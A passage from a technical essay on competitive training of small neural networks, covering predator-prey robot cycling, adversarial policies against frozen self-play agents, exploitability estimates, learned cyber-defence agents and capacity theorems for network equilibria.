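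The agents oscillated even though they trained against a pool of past opponents. Hammar and Stadler added the current policies to the pool every 50 iterations, which makes about 200 versions of each side by the end. The pool had room for 100,000, so none had to be dropped. A full history of opponents was enough to prevent cycling in rock-paper-scissors but not in this game, possibly because the agents seem to have drawn from the pool only about half the time.

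The three scenarios used the same networks, so network size can't explain why training settled in two of them and not in the other. A more likely cause is the number of good options the attacker has. Strong defences with a few weak points leave the attacker little choice. If every machine is equally weak, the attacker can take any route and the defender has to guess which one, as in matching pennies.

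### Robots with a few dozen parameters

Probably the best-documented cycle comes from far smaller controllers, in experiments that Nolfi and Floreano reported in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998). Miconi drew on these experiments in discussing historical and global progress. Nolfi and Floreano evolved controllers for two small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 centimetres wide, mostly in simulation. The predator had a camera. The prey could drive twice as fast, but its infrared sensors reached only 3 to 4 centimetres and had blind spots at the rear left and rear right.

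The predator's controller has 30 connection weights and 2 thresholds, and the prey's has 20 weights and 2 thresholds. At eight bits per number, that is 32 bytes for the predator and 22 for the prey. Populations of 100 predators and 100 prey evolved for 100 generations. Each individual competed against the opposing champions of the previous ten generations, and the best 20 on each side produced the next generation. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 steps of the wheels' control loop; otherwise the prey scored 1.

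In all ten runs, both sides switched between two kinds of behaviour:

| | Prey waits near a wall | Prey drives around fast |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Predator usually wins | Prey usually wins |
| Predator waits and pounces | Prey usually wins | Predator usually wins |

This predator-prey game has the same cycle as matching pennies, with chasing and waiting near a wall as the predator's heads and tails. When the predator chases, the prey does better by running. The predator then does better by waiting for the prey to come close. Once the predator waits, the prey is safest standing still, and then chasing works again.

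In the best run, the prey adopted fast driving in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. The predator found the waiting strategy in generation 10, dropped it after 28 generations and returned to it in generation 57. Averaged over the ten runs, the champions' results against opponents from all generations did not improve. The table simplifies the real pattern, because each cell covers many similar behaviours with different chances of success.

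The populations could go in circles only because they lost old skills. *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs* (2025) calls this evolutionary forgetting, in which useful traits disappear when the current opponents put no pressure on a population to keep them. Prey that run have no use for lying in wait, so they lose the skill and later generations have to rediscover it.

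Nolfi and Floreano attribute the cycling to the prey's sensors. When predators became good at chasing, the prey couldn't improve much at hiding because it often noticed the predator too late. A completely different behaviour was easier to find than an improvement to the existing one. In one run, the prey combined the two strategies by circling slowly and speeding off when it sensed a predator. This could in principle beat both kinds of predator, but it failed when the predator approached from a blind spot.

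To test this explanation, they gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view. Both sides then improved over the generations instead of falling into cycles. The camera also increased the prey's controller from 22 parameters to 32, though the extra ten only connect the camera inputs to the wheels. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of better information from that of a larger controller. Still, a network of only 32 parameters was enough to get out of the cycle once the prey had a wider view.

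Making the robots cope with five different arenas helped less. The idea was that avoiding obstacles stays useful whatever the opponent does, so a sudden change of behaviour would hurt performance more. Some runs progressed, but the average rose slightly for only the first 20 generations.

### When it is better to keep switching

Nolfi and Floreano then took the best individuals from each experiment and evolved new opponents from scratch against each one, keeping that champion fixed for 100 generations. In three of their four set-ups, this always produced opponents with optimal or nearly optimal results, even where the champions had been improving steadily. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that in some tasks a simple, specialised strategy can always defeat any single strategy, however general.

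On one account, a cycle isn't always a failure. When no strategy works against all opponents, or when one exists but small changes to the current policy are very unlikely to reach it, the better choice is a simple policy that suits the current opponent and is easy to change into the next one needed. If a general strategy exists and is within reach, gradual improvement should work better.

The conclusion applies to single, fairly predictable behaviours. In matching pennies, an opponent can exploit any predictable strategy, but not one that chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. A controller that could randomise between hiding and running might not need to cycle, although a limited network may not have such an equilibrium strategy. The advice also assumes that the agent can keep changing. A defender on a factory gateway usually has fixed weights after installation, so it would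 remain at whatever stage of the cycle it had reached when training ended.

In the remaining set-up, both robots carried lamps and could sense each other's light in an arena with 13 obstacles. In eight of ten attempts, the newly bred predators caught the frozen prey less than 15% of the time. They failed because almost none of them caught anything at the start, so selection had no differences in success to act on. Their failure doesn't prove that the prey was hard to beat, since predators that had evolved alongside prey caught the best prey at least 25% of the time in nine of ten runs. New prey, by contrast, always learned to escape the best predators.

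### Progress that lasts

Two decades later, Simione and Nolfi (2019) showed in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that the cycling could be overcome. They evolved predators and prey for 150,000 generations, compared with 100 in the earlier work, with a population of 80 on each side. The controllers had 442 parameters and ten internal neurons, whose connections to one another gave the controllers some memory.

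The new method is based on the ordinary machine learning practice of testing a model on data it hasn't trained on. Ten individuals evolve against ten selected opponents for 100 generations. The method then tests them, together with the 80 existing members of their population, against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80. A change that helps against the ten training opponents but hurts against the other 70 therefore tends to disappear.

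Simione and Nolfi compared three versions, with five runs each:

- The standard version also chooses training opponents that are vulnerable to different strategies, and gives extra credit for beating strong opponents.
- The simplified version leaves these two features out.
- The vanilla version has no held-out opponents, so every individual evolves against all 80.

The table gives the last generation up to which they found statistically significant progress:

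| Version | Against earlier opponents: predators / prey | Against the final opponents: predators / prey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 130,000 / 140,000 | 80,000 / 120,000 |
| Simplified | 140,000 / 140,000 | 90,000 / 110,000 |
| Vanilla | None | None |

A predator would score 1 for an instant catch. By the end of the standard runs, predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey had improved too, scoring about 0.75 against current predators and about 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. Predators had become much better even when their scores against their contemporaries barely changed, as the Red Queen argument allows.

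Simione and Nolfi count the improvement against the final opponents as global progress because earlier generations had never met them, but those opponents come from the same run and may share its peculiarities. Robots from the standard version also scored significantly better against opponents from the other two versions than against opponents from their own, which is stronger evidence of global progress. The generation counts come from many one-tailed tests with five runs per version, so their exact values are less certain than the contrast with the vanilla version.

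The way each version selected its robots, rather than the size of its network, determined whether it made lasting progress. All three versions used the same 442-parameter controllers for the same number of generations. The vanilla version made no lasting progress even though it trained each robot against eight times as many opponents at once. The pattern stayed the same when Simione and Nolfi added an obstacle to the arena.

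A later comparison by the group suggests that their held-out test isn't the only way to avoid going in circles. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca gave four methods the same budget of 75 billion simulation steps. The first trained against a random sample of all earlier champions. The second kept a limited archive of the strongest earlier opponents, the third filled a shared archive from ten separate populations, and the fourth was a revised version of the held-out test. The learning rule was closer to reinforcement learning this time, because it estimated a gradient from 40 slightly altered copies of each controller and moved the weights along it.

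All four methods eventually produced global progress, but they differed in how fast they improved and how often they regressed. The held-out test did best. Nolfi and Pagliuca also call it the only method that produced global progress during evolution. This seems to contradict the success of the other three, unless the claim refers to progress without long setbacks. The held-out test is their group's own method, and the comparison covers only one task. All four methods worked with the 5,000-parameter controllers mentioned earlier.

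## Weaknesses that a new attacker finds

Even a defender that improves steadily, without cycling, trains against only the attackers in its own training run. According to premise 2, this leaves weaknesses that a new attacker can find.

The weights of the network show how such a weakness can arise. Suppose the company's attacker never goes near the fourth server, and that server's six readings stay at zero throughout training. The defender's network multiplies each reading x_j by a weight w_ij before passing it to hidden unit i. Training changes this weight in proportion to

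$$\frac{\partial J_D}{\partial w_{ij}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta_i\,x_j\,\big]$$

where δ_i measures how much the defender's reward would change if the hidden unit received slightly more input. If x_j is always zero, the product is zero too. The 6 × 64 = 384 weights between the fourth server and the first hidden layer therefore keep the random values they started with. When somebody finally attacks that server, its readings jump and the random weights feed noise into all 64 hidden units. The defender may then do worse than miss the attack, because the noise can also disturb its protection of the other three servers. Real readings are rarely exactly zero, but the network learns little from one that barely changes.

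In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast *AXRP*, the machine learning researcher Adam Gleave described how two agents that train together can share a blind spot. Neither has any incentive to fix it, because the other never exploits it.

### Attacking a frozen defender

A designer can search for such gaps with a re-attack test, in which a new attacker starts from random weights and trains against the frozen defender until its results stop improving. If L(D, A) is the average loss of defender D to attacker A, V is the value of the game, and Â is the attacker that came out of this training, then

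$$\underbrace{L(D,\hat A)-V}_{\text{estimate}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\max_A L(D,A)-V}_{\text{exploitability}}$$

The damage that a new attacker does is a lower bound on the damage that the best possible attacker could do. If it is high, the defender is proven weak, but it may be low only because the new attacker learned badly.

For example, the coin-flipping defender in the two-server game has an exploitability of 0.75. If the new attacker stops learning when it attacks the database 80% of the time, it gains 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3, and the estimated exploitability is 0.55. If it gets stuck attacking only the web server, it gains 0.5 and the estimate is −0.25, although exploitability cannot be negative.

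*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) tested how close learned estimates of exploitability come to the exact value. The tests used Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, and Leduc poker, a small version of poker, because a computer can calculate the exact best response in both. The attacker combined a neural network with a look-ahead search that can use the victim's policy.

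| Game | Victim | Exact figure | Learned estimate | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Plays at random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained by reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Plays at random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained by reinforcement learning | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |

(Each figure adds up the shortfalls of both players. In larger games nobody knows V, but it cancels out of this sum because one side's loss is the other's gain. A designer who attacks only the defender has to work with the raw loss instead.)

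The trained victims were slightly more exploitable than players that moved at random. A strong general opponent would have missed much of this weakness. A near-equilibrium strategy won only 30% of what it could have won from the trained Leduc player, because it plays safely and does not target mistakes.

The estimates were less reliable in a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em. Against a player that always calls, the learned attacker found 69% of the exploitability, while an older method designed for poker found 99%. Against a random player, the learned attacker found 99% and the poker method 65%. Running several kinds of attack and keeping the highest estimate therefore makes sense, though that estimate is still a lower bound on exploitability.

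Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero to play chess. Their attacker could exploit the copy saved after 50,000 training batches, but not the copies saved after 100,000 or more. They think the attacker never won a game against the later copies and so had nothing to learn from, like the new predators that Nolfi and Floreano bred against frozen prey. Yet the chess program wasn't especially strong, since it couldn't beat the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess engine, without looking ahead.

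They also suggest recording how much training the attacker needs. A good chess player who loses to one clever line of play is just as exploitable as a player who always resigns, but the clever line takes much longer to find. (Their attacker also beat a Go program, and needed longer when the program could search further ahead.)

### Winning by falling over

Nolfi and Floreano attacked frozen champions in the 1990s. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) reported the founding experiment for modern reinforcement learning. The victims were simulated robots that OpenAI had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents. The robots played a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line.

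Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained new attackers against it with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the steps used to train the victim. The attackers could observe the victim's actions but not its weights, and they received a reward only at the end of each game. Training each attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker that had trained with the runner won 48% of games, while the new blocker won 87%. The new blocker stayed on the ground with its limbs contorted, and the runner fell over without being touched.

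Opponents that didn't move, or moved at random, won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, though they won 30% to 50% in the penalty shootout. Strange behaviour alone therefore usually isn't enough to beat a victim. The researchers also blindfolded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker's position with a constant. The blindfolded runner lost 78% of games to the normal blocker but won 99% against the new one, so the new blocker had been winning through what the runner saw, without getting in its way.

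Gleave's tentative best guess, which he gave to Filan, is that the victim had learned to respond to its opponent's posture. Small responses help against a normal opponent, but an extreme posture can trigger a response large enough to make the victim lose its balance.

The researchers also applied their attack method to the victims' original opponents, which already won many of their games. These opponents didn't improve, whereas attackers that started from random weights did. Gleave concludes that the victim and its partner had reached a local equilibrium, in which neither could gain from a small change to its policy. A completely different policy could still beat the victim. A re-attack test should therefore start with a new attacker instead of continuing to train the old one.

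The experiment by Gleave and colleagues is strong evidence that self-play can leave serious weaknesses, but it doesn't establish that co-adaptation causes them. Their victims beat a range of opponents, so Gleave and colleagues say the victims were not closely tied to their training partners, unlike the laser-tag players of Lanctot and colleagues. If so, a defender can do well in cross-play and still fail a re-attack test. The experiment also had no comparison group of victims trained in another way, so the weaknesses might have come from fitting one partner too closely, or from the fact that no training run covers every position a humanoid body can take.

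The victims' networks were small, with two layers of 64 units. With layers that size, a network would need thousands of inputs before it no longer counted as small, and a robot's joints don't supply that many. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for small networks, but this experiment can't show whether large ones would have resisted the attacks better.

### Repairing the victim

An obvious remedy is to train the victim further against the attacker that beat it. Gleave and colleagues tried this with the runner in two ways. One used only the new attacker, and the other randomly chose either the new attacker or the normal blocker for each game.

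| Runner | New attacker wins | Normal blocker wins | Fresh attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 48% | (not applicable) |
| Repaired against the new attacker only | About 10% | Far more than before, as the runner forgot how to play it | At least as often as the first attacker did before the repair |
| Repaired against both | About 10% | 57% | At least as often as the first attacker did before the repair |

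Both repairs worked against the attacker they were designed for, but neither stopped a new attacker trained against the repaired runner. The mixed repair preserved most of the runner's ability against the normal blocker.

The new attackers, however, won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first attacker had made it fall without contact. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that the repairs removed the runner's confusion, and that more rounds of repair might protect against a wider range of attackers. One round is not enough to tell whether new attackers would eventually stop finding ways to win.

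### How many inputs the attacker controls

The attack was much less successful in sumo wrestling between four-legged "ant" robots than between humanoids. An ant's joint positions supply 15 of its opponent's inputs, compared with 24 for a humanoid. Gleave and colleagues had expected this result because image classifiers also seem easier to fool when they have more inputs. An attacker that can influence more of the victim's inputs can present more combinations that did not occur in its training.

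However, ants and humanoids also differ in stability. An ant has four legs and a low centre of gravity, so it is harder to knock over no matter how confused it gets. Gleave acknowledged this problem in his interview, and Filan suggested matching an ant attacker against a humanoid victim to separate the two effects. Comparing two body types is weak evidence for a general rule.

If the rule holds, it might help some small agents. The Crazyflie policy has 17 inputs, and if they all describe the drone's own motion, another drone could influence them only by pushing the Crazyflie or disturbing the air around it. But having fewer inputs can make an agent worse at its job, as the blindfolded runner's results against the normal blocker show.

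The company's defender is in a worse position, because an intruder can raise many of its readings at will.

The risk here depends on how many inputs the attacker controls, which has little to do with the number of parameters. Halving the defender's 24 readings would remove only 12 × 64 = 768 of its 6,020 parameters. Widening its hidden layers to 512 units would multiply the parameters by 46 without adding any inputs. A small network is safer in this respect only if its designer also gives the attacker less to influence.

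Memory further complicates the count of possible inputs, because an opponent can send a network with memory a whole sequence of them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player makes only one of three moves per round, but a victim that remembers many rounds can face a very large number of possible histories. Gleave said early experiments suggested that attacks on such players were possible, at least under some training set-ups.

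### Defenders of computer networks

A network intruder has a harder task than the contorted blocker. The blocker wins if the runner fails to finish, so it only needs to confuse the runner. An intruder has to confuse the defender and also complete the break-in, so it is more like the kicker in the penalty shootout. Gleave told Filan that he expected successful kicker attacks to exist but to be harder to learn, because the kicker has to disable the goalkeeper and then score.

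The humanoid sumo results support the same conclusion. An attacker that falls over loses, so the attackers learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle its attacker. But attackers won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, fewer than normal opponents won.

Cyber-defence researchers have often tested their agents against much weaker opponents than this. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They judged that 23 failed to deal with changing conditions, most often by assuming that other actors, such as the attacker, behave in a fixed way.

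They also trained defenders for a simulated network of 13 machines. One scripted attacker, B-line, heads straight for the critical server. Another, Meander, tries to take over the entire network on the way. A perfect defender would score zero:

| Defender trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

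These results show how poorly a defender can cope with behaviour it hasn't met in training, though they aren't an example of co-adaptation, because neither attacker learns. McFadden and colleagues recommend training against varied attackers, since the defender trained on both did better than each specialist against the attacker that specialist hadn't trained on. But its worst score, −79.2, was almost the same as that of the defender trained only on Meander, and was an improvement only over that of the defender trained on B-line.

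A defender can also fail against the same attacker when the turn order changes. One defender that had always moved before the attacker in training scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that training against simplistic or predictable attackers produces brittle defenders that will have little success on real networks. Their paper grew out of a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government, so it relies more on expert judgement than on new experiments. They accept fixed attackers for early debugging but recommend training attackers and defenders together where feasible. This should expose a defender to more varied attacks than a scripted attacker would, although OpenAI's robots also trained against learning opponents and still had serious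 weaknesses.

The most direct evidence comes from *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026). In its simulations, learned defenders that had held up against scripted attackers did far worse against an adaptive one.

Retraining can help defenders recover. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) let attackers flood a machine with traffic and break in with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. The defenders hadn't trained against either ability. After further training against attackers that had learned to use these abilities, the defenders did much better against them and stayed robust against the original scripted attackers. This result is more encouraging than that of the runner that forgot its normal opponent. However, the runner with the mixed repair also handled the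 attackers from its retraining fairly well, then lost to a new one.

### When nobody can retrain the defender

A defender on a remote device may be unable to retrain. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster from the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, discusses military defenders "at the edge", meaning on equipment in the field instead of in a data centre. Limited connectivity, safety rules and security rules restrict live retraining and updates there, while adversaries probably have ample resources and expertise. The attacker can therefore keep learning after the defender has stopped. Miles presents this as a reason to want robust agents but does not measure how often it happens.

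The poster also reports that a training method from the defence company BAE Systems reduced a defender's exploitability in one simulated network from 39.52 to −12.50, and interprets the negative number as showing that the attacker couldn't win. Exploitability here means the extra reward an attacker gets by switching from its current tactics to the best ones it can learn against this defender. The true figure can't be below zero, because the attacker could always keep its current tactics. The −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did worse than the existing one, as in the two-server example where the new attacker got stuck on the web server. The defender had become harder for that learning method to attack, but it may still have had weaknesses.

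A more thorough search would take more computation. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) say that learning best responses takes a lot of computation in cyber-defence, and that assurance, meaning good grounds for trusting a defender, is an open problem. Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day for their chess and Go experiments.

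### Does unlimited practice make the test unfair?

Gleave told Filan that if someone could erase his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a way to make him reliably do something stupid. Almost any player might have such weaknesses, but real opponents rarely get so many attempts. An attacker that took one action per second on the company's live network would need about 231 days to complete 20 million steps, and staff would probably notice the failed attempts long before then.

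The objection is much weaker if the attacker can practise on a copy. Someone who captures a drone or buys the same model of factory gateway may be able to run its network privately in a simulator millions of times. The attacker wouldn't need to read the weights, since Gleave and colleagues needed only the victim's actions. Any weakness the attacker found would also exist in every other device with the same weights.

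Gleave and colleagues chose to attack frozen policies because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a policy and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. A frozen policy can't learn from a loss, so it would make the same mistake every time. Gleave would like to build policies that adapt after being fooled once, but current reinforcement learning is too slow for this. A football-playing robot could lose many matches before collecting even a million steps of experience.

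The objection still applies if the attacker can't get a copy of the defender or build a realistic simulation. A designer can also make practice less useful by changing the defender regularly, but the changes would have to be substantial. The new attackers that Gleave and colleagues trained against the repaired runners also beat the original runner, which they had never practised against.

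## What a small network cannot represent in a contest

Better training can't fix a weakness if the defender's network can't represent the policy that would fix it. According to the first half of premise 3, small networks have this problem more often because they have less room to cover many opponents. Capacity, the range of behaviours a network of a given size can represent, can limit what a defender can guarantee, but it is much less clear that networks of a few thousand parameters reach that limit.

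### Four doors

Suppose an attacker picks one of four equally valuable doors and a defender guards one. The defender stops the attack if both choose the same door. Each side's policy can randomise over at most two doors, with any probabilities.

If the defender commits first, the attacker knows its probabilities and uses a door that the defender never guards, so the defender's guaranteed stop rate is 0. If the attacker commits first, its best option is to split its attacks evenly between two doors. The defender then guards one of them and stops half the attacks.

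No pair of two-door policies is stable. Let s be the pair's stop rate. The defender can always switch to a policy that stops at least half of the current attacks, which gains it at least 0.5 − s. The attacker can always switch to an unguarded door, which lowers the stop rate to 0 and gains it s. The two gains add up to at least 0.5, so at least one side can gain 0.25 or more by changing its policy.

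The same argument works for any restricted family of strategies in any two-player zero-sum game, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues show in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024). An equilibrium exists exactly when the payoff doesn't depend on which side commits first. If it does depend on that, then whatever strategies the two sides play, one of them can gain at least half of the difference in payoff by switching. This case differs from matching pennies, where the two agents circled an equilibrium that both could represent.

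With all four doors available, each side picks every door a quarter of the time, and the stop rate is 0.25 whoever commits first. The limits can also apply to one side only:

| Who is limited to two doors | Stop rate if the defender commits first | Stop rate if the attacker commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the defender | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only the attacker | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |

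The middle column is the one that matters to a designer, because it gives the stop rate that the defender can count on against any attacker. It depends only on the defender's own limit. A two-door defender always has an exploitability of 0.25, however it was trained. Being able to cover three doors wouldn't help either, since the attacker would use the fourth. (If the fourth door led to a broom cupboard, leaving it open would cost very little.)

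The defender can get around this limit without a better policy by keeping two policies and flipping a fair coin before each game to choose between them. One policy splits its time evenly between doors 1 and 2, and the other does the same for doors 3 and 4. The defender then guards each door a quarter of the time, which restores its guarantee to 0.25. If the attacker does the same, the pair is in equilibrium. Training methods that keep populations of policies use this approach.

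### When size is the limit

The two-door limit stands in for limited capacity, and no real network has it. A policy network normally ends in a softmax, which turns its scores into probabilities that add up to one. A probability mixture over four doors has three free numbers, because the fourth probability follows from the others. The 6,020-parameter defender could produce the equilibrium mixture using only the four biases of its output layer.

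The result also depends on the kind of limit. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) studies a limit on randomness, measured as entropy in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. A defender that uses one bit to choose evenly between two doors guarantees nothing, because the attacker can pick an unguarded door. A defender that guards one door about 81% of the time and each of the other three about 6.3% also uses one bit, but it guarantees a stop rate of 0.063, a quarter of the best rate possible without the limit.

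The four-door example also shows a gap in premise 3, because covering many opponents does not always require a network to store a separate response to each. A defender that guards each door a quarter of the time does equally well against all attackers without recognising any of them. When one mixture works against every opponent, the number of opponents does not affect the size of network required.

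Network size starts to matter when the right mixture depends on many observations. If each of the company defender's 24 readings is either high or low, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns. If every pattern called for its own unrelated mixture over the four servers, the defender would need about 50 million free numbers. It has 6,020 parameters and the wider version has 277,508, both far too few.

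The right response is unlikely to be this irregular. A rule such as "protect a server more often if it has many failed logins, and more often still if it holds the database" covers all 16.8 million patterns with only a few numbers. A small network is at a disadvantage only if a good policy has more exceptions than the small network can store, but few enough for a larger one to handle. Nobody can tell from the number of inputs alone whether a particular security or robotics task falls into that range.

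Some limits don't depend on the network's size. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten her first choice. She can score only if both choices agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If she flips a fair coin each time, her choices disagree in half of all games. If she always shoots to the same side, the goalkeeper can always block her. The game has no equilibrium, but it has one if she can commit beforehand to either "left both times" or "right both times".

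A policy network without memory is in the shooter's position if it randomises every move separately and can't observe its own earlier moves. A little memory solves this, though adding parameters alone doesn't. Simione and Nolfi's 442-parameter controllers had some memory. An even smaller change would be to draw a random number at the start of each game and feed it to the network at every move. This extra input would add 64 parameters to the company's defender.

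### Why a larger network can stand in for a mixture

The main theoretical result about capacity in contests also starts from a random input. In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2021), Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues asked why people succeed in training a single pair of networks against each other when an equilibrium between two networks might not exist. In their model, a network turns random noise into an action, so its weights determine how often it takes each action.

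The classical theorems that guarantee an equilibrium require a well-behaved payoff and a convex set of available strategies. In the simplest case, the payoff changes linearly as a side moves from one strategy to another. A set of strategies is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The set of two-door policies is not convex, because a mixture of two of them can cover four doors.

Networks seem to fail both tests. Take a defender with a single weight θ that guards door 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It guards the door 0.2% of the time at θ = −6 and 88% of the time at θ = 2. A defender that flips a fair coin to choose between these two policies guards the door 44% of the time, but a network with the average weight, θ = −2, guards it only 12% of the time. The payoff is also nonlinear in θ, and with thousands of weights it can have any number of local maxima and minima.

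Gidel and colleagues point out that the irregularity comes only from describing the game in terms of weights. In terms of policies, flipping a coin between two of them earns exactly the average of their payoffs, which meets the first requirement. To meet the second, they add all the missing mixtures to the set of policies the network can represent, forming the set's convex hull. For the two-door policies, the convex hull contains every way of choosing among four doors. If both sides can use any policy in their convex hulls and the weights are bounded, the game has a value again.

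The equilibrium may then be a mixture of a great many networks, so the next step is to find out how many are needed to approximate it. If we draw K networks at random from the ideal mixture, each with q parameters, their average result against any one opponent will be close to the ideal result, just as an opinion poll is close to the true figure. The chance of missing by more than ε shrinks exponentially with Kε². But the average has to be close against all opponents at once, and the number of noticeably different opponents grows exponentially with q, their number of parameters. K therefore has to grow in proportion to q/ε².

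Finally, one larger network can do the work of all K. It takes a random number between 0 and 1, divides that range into K equal slices, and uses a different small network on each slice. In the four-door game, a number below 0.5 could select the policy for doors 1 and 2, and a higher number the policy for doors 3 and 4. The larger network needs roughly K × q parameters. Call this total p, and leave out constants and a logarithm:

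$$p\;\approx\;K\,q\;\approx\;\frac{q^2}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad q\;\approx\;\varepsilon\sqrt{p}$$

So for each side there is a network with p parameters that no opponent with about ε√p parameters can beat by more than ε.

### What the bound means for small networks

For the 6,020-parameter defender and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the formula gives a limit of 0.1 × 77.6, or about 8 opponent parameters. An opponent with one input, one hidden unit and four outputs has ten parameters, which already exceeds this limit. To be safe against opponents with 100 parameters, the defender would need about a million.

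The constants make this much worse. The proof gives the full bound as

$$q\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2D}\sqrt{\frac{p}{\ln\!\big(4LR\sqrt{p}/\varepsilon\big)}}\;-\;6$$

where D is the largest difference that one side's choice can make to the payoff, R is the largest weight allowed, and L measures how quickly the payoff can change with the weights. Taking D = 1, L = 1 and R = 100 as an illustration, and keeping ε at 0.1, gives:

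| Parameters of the defender | Safe against opponents of this size, without constants | With constants |
|---|---|---|
| 6,020 | 8 | No guarantee (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 277,508 | 53 | About 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | About 7 |

With these constants, safety against opponents with 100 parameters would take a network of nearly 80 million.

These numbers are the network sizes that this particular proof requires. They are sufficient but not necessary, so they don't show that smaller networks must fail. The proof builds a mixture by joining K separate networks, which is wasteful because the networks share no parameters. In the four-door game, three free parameters are enough for a defender that no attacker of any size can exploit.

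The theorem also covers a narrow class of games. The payoff must be linear in both sides' policies, the weights must be bounded, and any network that produces random actions must use ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero) and take a single random number as its input. Gidel and colleagues think other kinds of unit would work too, but describe the extension to more inputs as very challenging. The company's defender takes 24 readings as input, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Even where the theorem does apply, it guarantees only that a good network exists, and training may not find it.

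Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would be of limited use in security because it covers only much smaller opponents, and an attacker's network may well be larger than the defender's.

### A small network that learned to mix

Gidel and colleagues tested what networks can do in practice by training two of them to play Colonel Blotto, a game that the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two commanders divide equal armies among several battlefields without seeing each other's plans. Whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it, and each commander tries to win as many battlefields as possible.

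No single plan is safe. With three battlefields, an even split loses two to an opponent who sends half their army to each. Sending everybody to one battlefield loses the other two. A good player therefore has to be unpredictable, but there are so many possible plans that listing a probability for each quickly becomes impractical.

The networks had four hidden layers of 16 units, took 16 random numbers as input, and returned the share of the army to send to each of three battlefields. Each network had 1,139 parameters, fewer than any of the small policy networks above except the evolved controllers. Both sides learned by gradient steps on a smoothed version of the payoff that gives partial credit for near misses.

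As training went on, the networks stopped using the even split and the all-in plans. To measure how exploitable the networks were, the researchers drew 5,000 plans from a trained network and searched for the single plan that did best against all of them. Averaged over 40 random seeds, the gain from this best reply fell as the networks converged. The search might have missed a better reply, but the space of plans is small, since each plan is just three shares that add up to one.

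For a network with 1,139 parameters and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the bound guarantees safety only against opponents with three parameters, even when its constants are dropped. The networks did far better than that using 16 random inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover. This is good evidence that a small network can learn to be unpredictable, but it doesn't show how small networks cope with complicated observations, because a Blotto player observes nothing before it moves.

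### Width and the path to an equilibrium

Even if a small network could represent a good policy, training might reach that policy more easily in a large network. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer, trained by alternating gradient steps. For a network with d inputs and n training examples, training is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium if the hidden layer has on the order of n³/d units. For comparable problems without an opponent, a width proportional to n is enough.

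The proof uses the extra width to ensure that small changes to the weights can move the network's outputs in every direction throughout training. If the outputs can barely move in one direction, some strategies remain unexplored, and training may settle on a pair of strategies that isn't an equilibrium. A wide network with random starting weights is very likely to avoid this.

The theorem requires very wide networks. It needs at least as many examples as inputs, so a defender with 24 readings needs at least n = 24 examples. Ignoring constants again, that means about 24³/24 = 576 hidden units, while the company's defender has 64 per layer. With 1,000 examples, the theorem requires more than 40 million units. Practical networks learn from far more examples with far fewer units, so this bound, too, is of little use for estimating how large a network has to be.

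Adversarial reinforcement learning also doesn't meet all of the theorem's assumptions. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis assume that an equilibrium exists, that the examples stay fixed, and that the payoff contains terms that pull each side towards a definite answer. Attackers and defenders that learn from their own games keep producing new examples, and the plain four-door payoff has no term that pulls either side towards a particular mixture. The theorem gives a plausible reason why width could help, but it isn't evidence that a 64-unit defender gets stuck.

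### Pairs that only look stable

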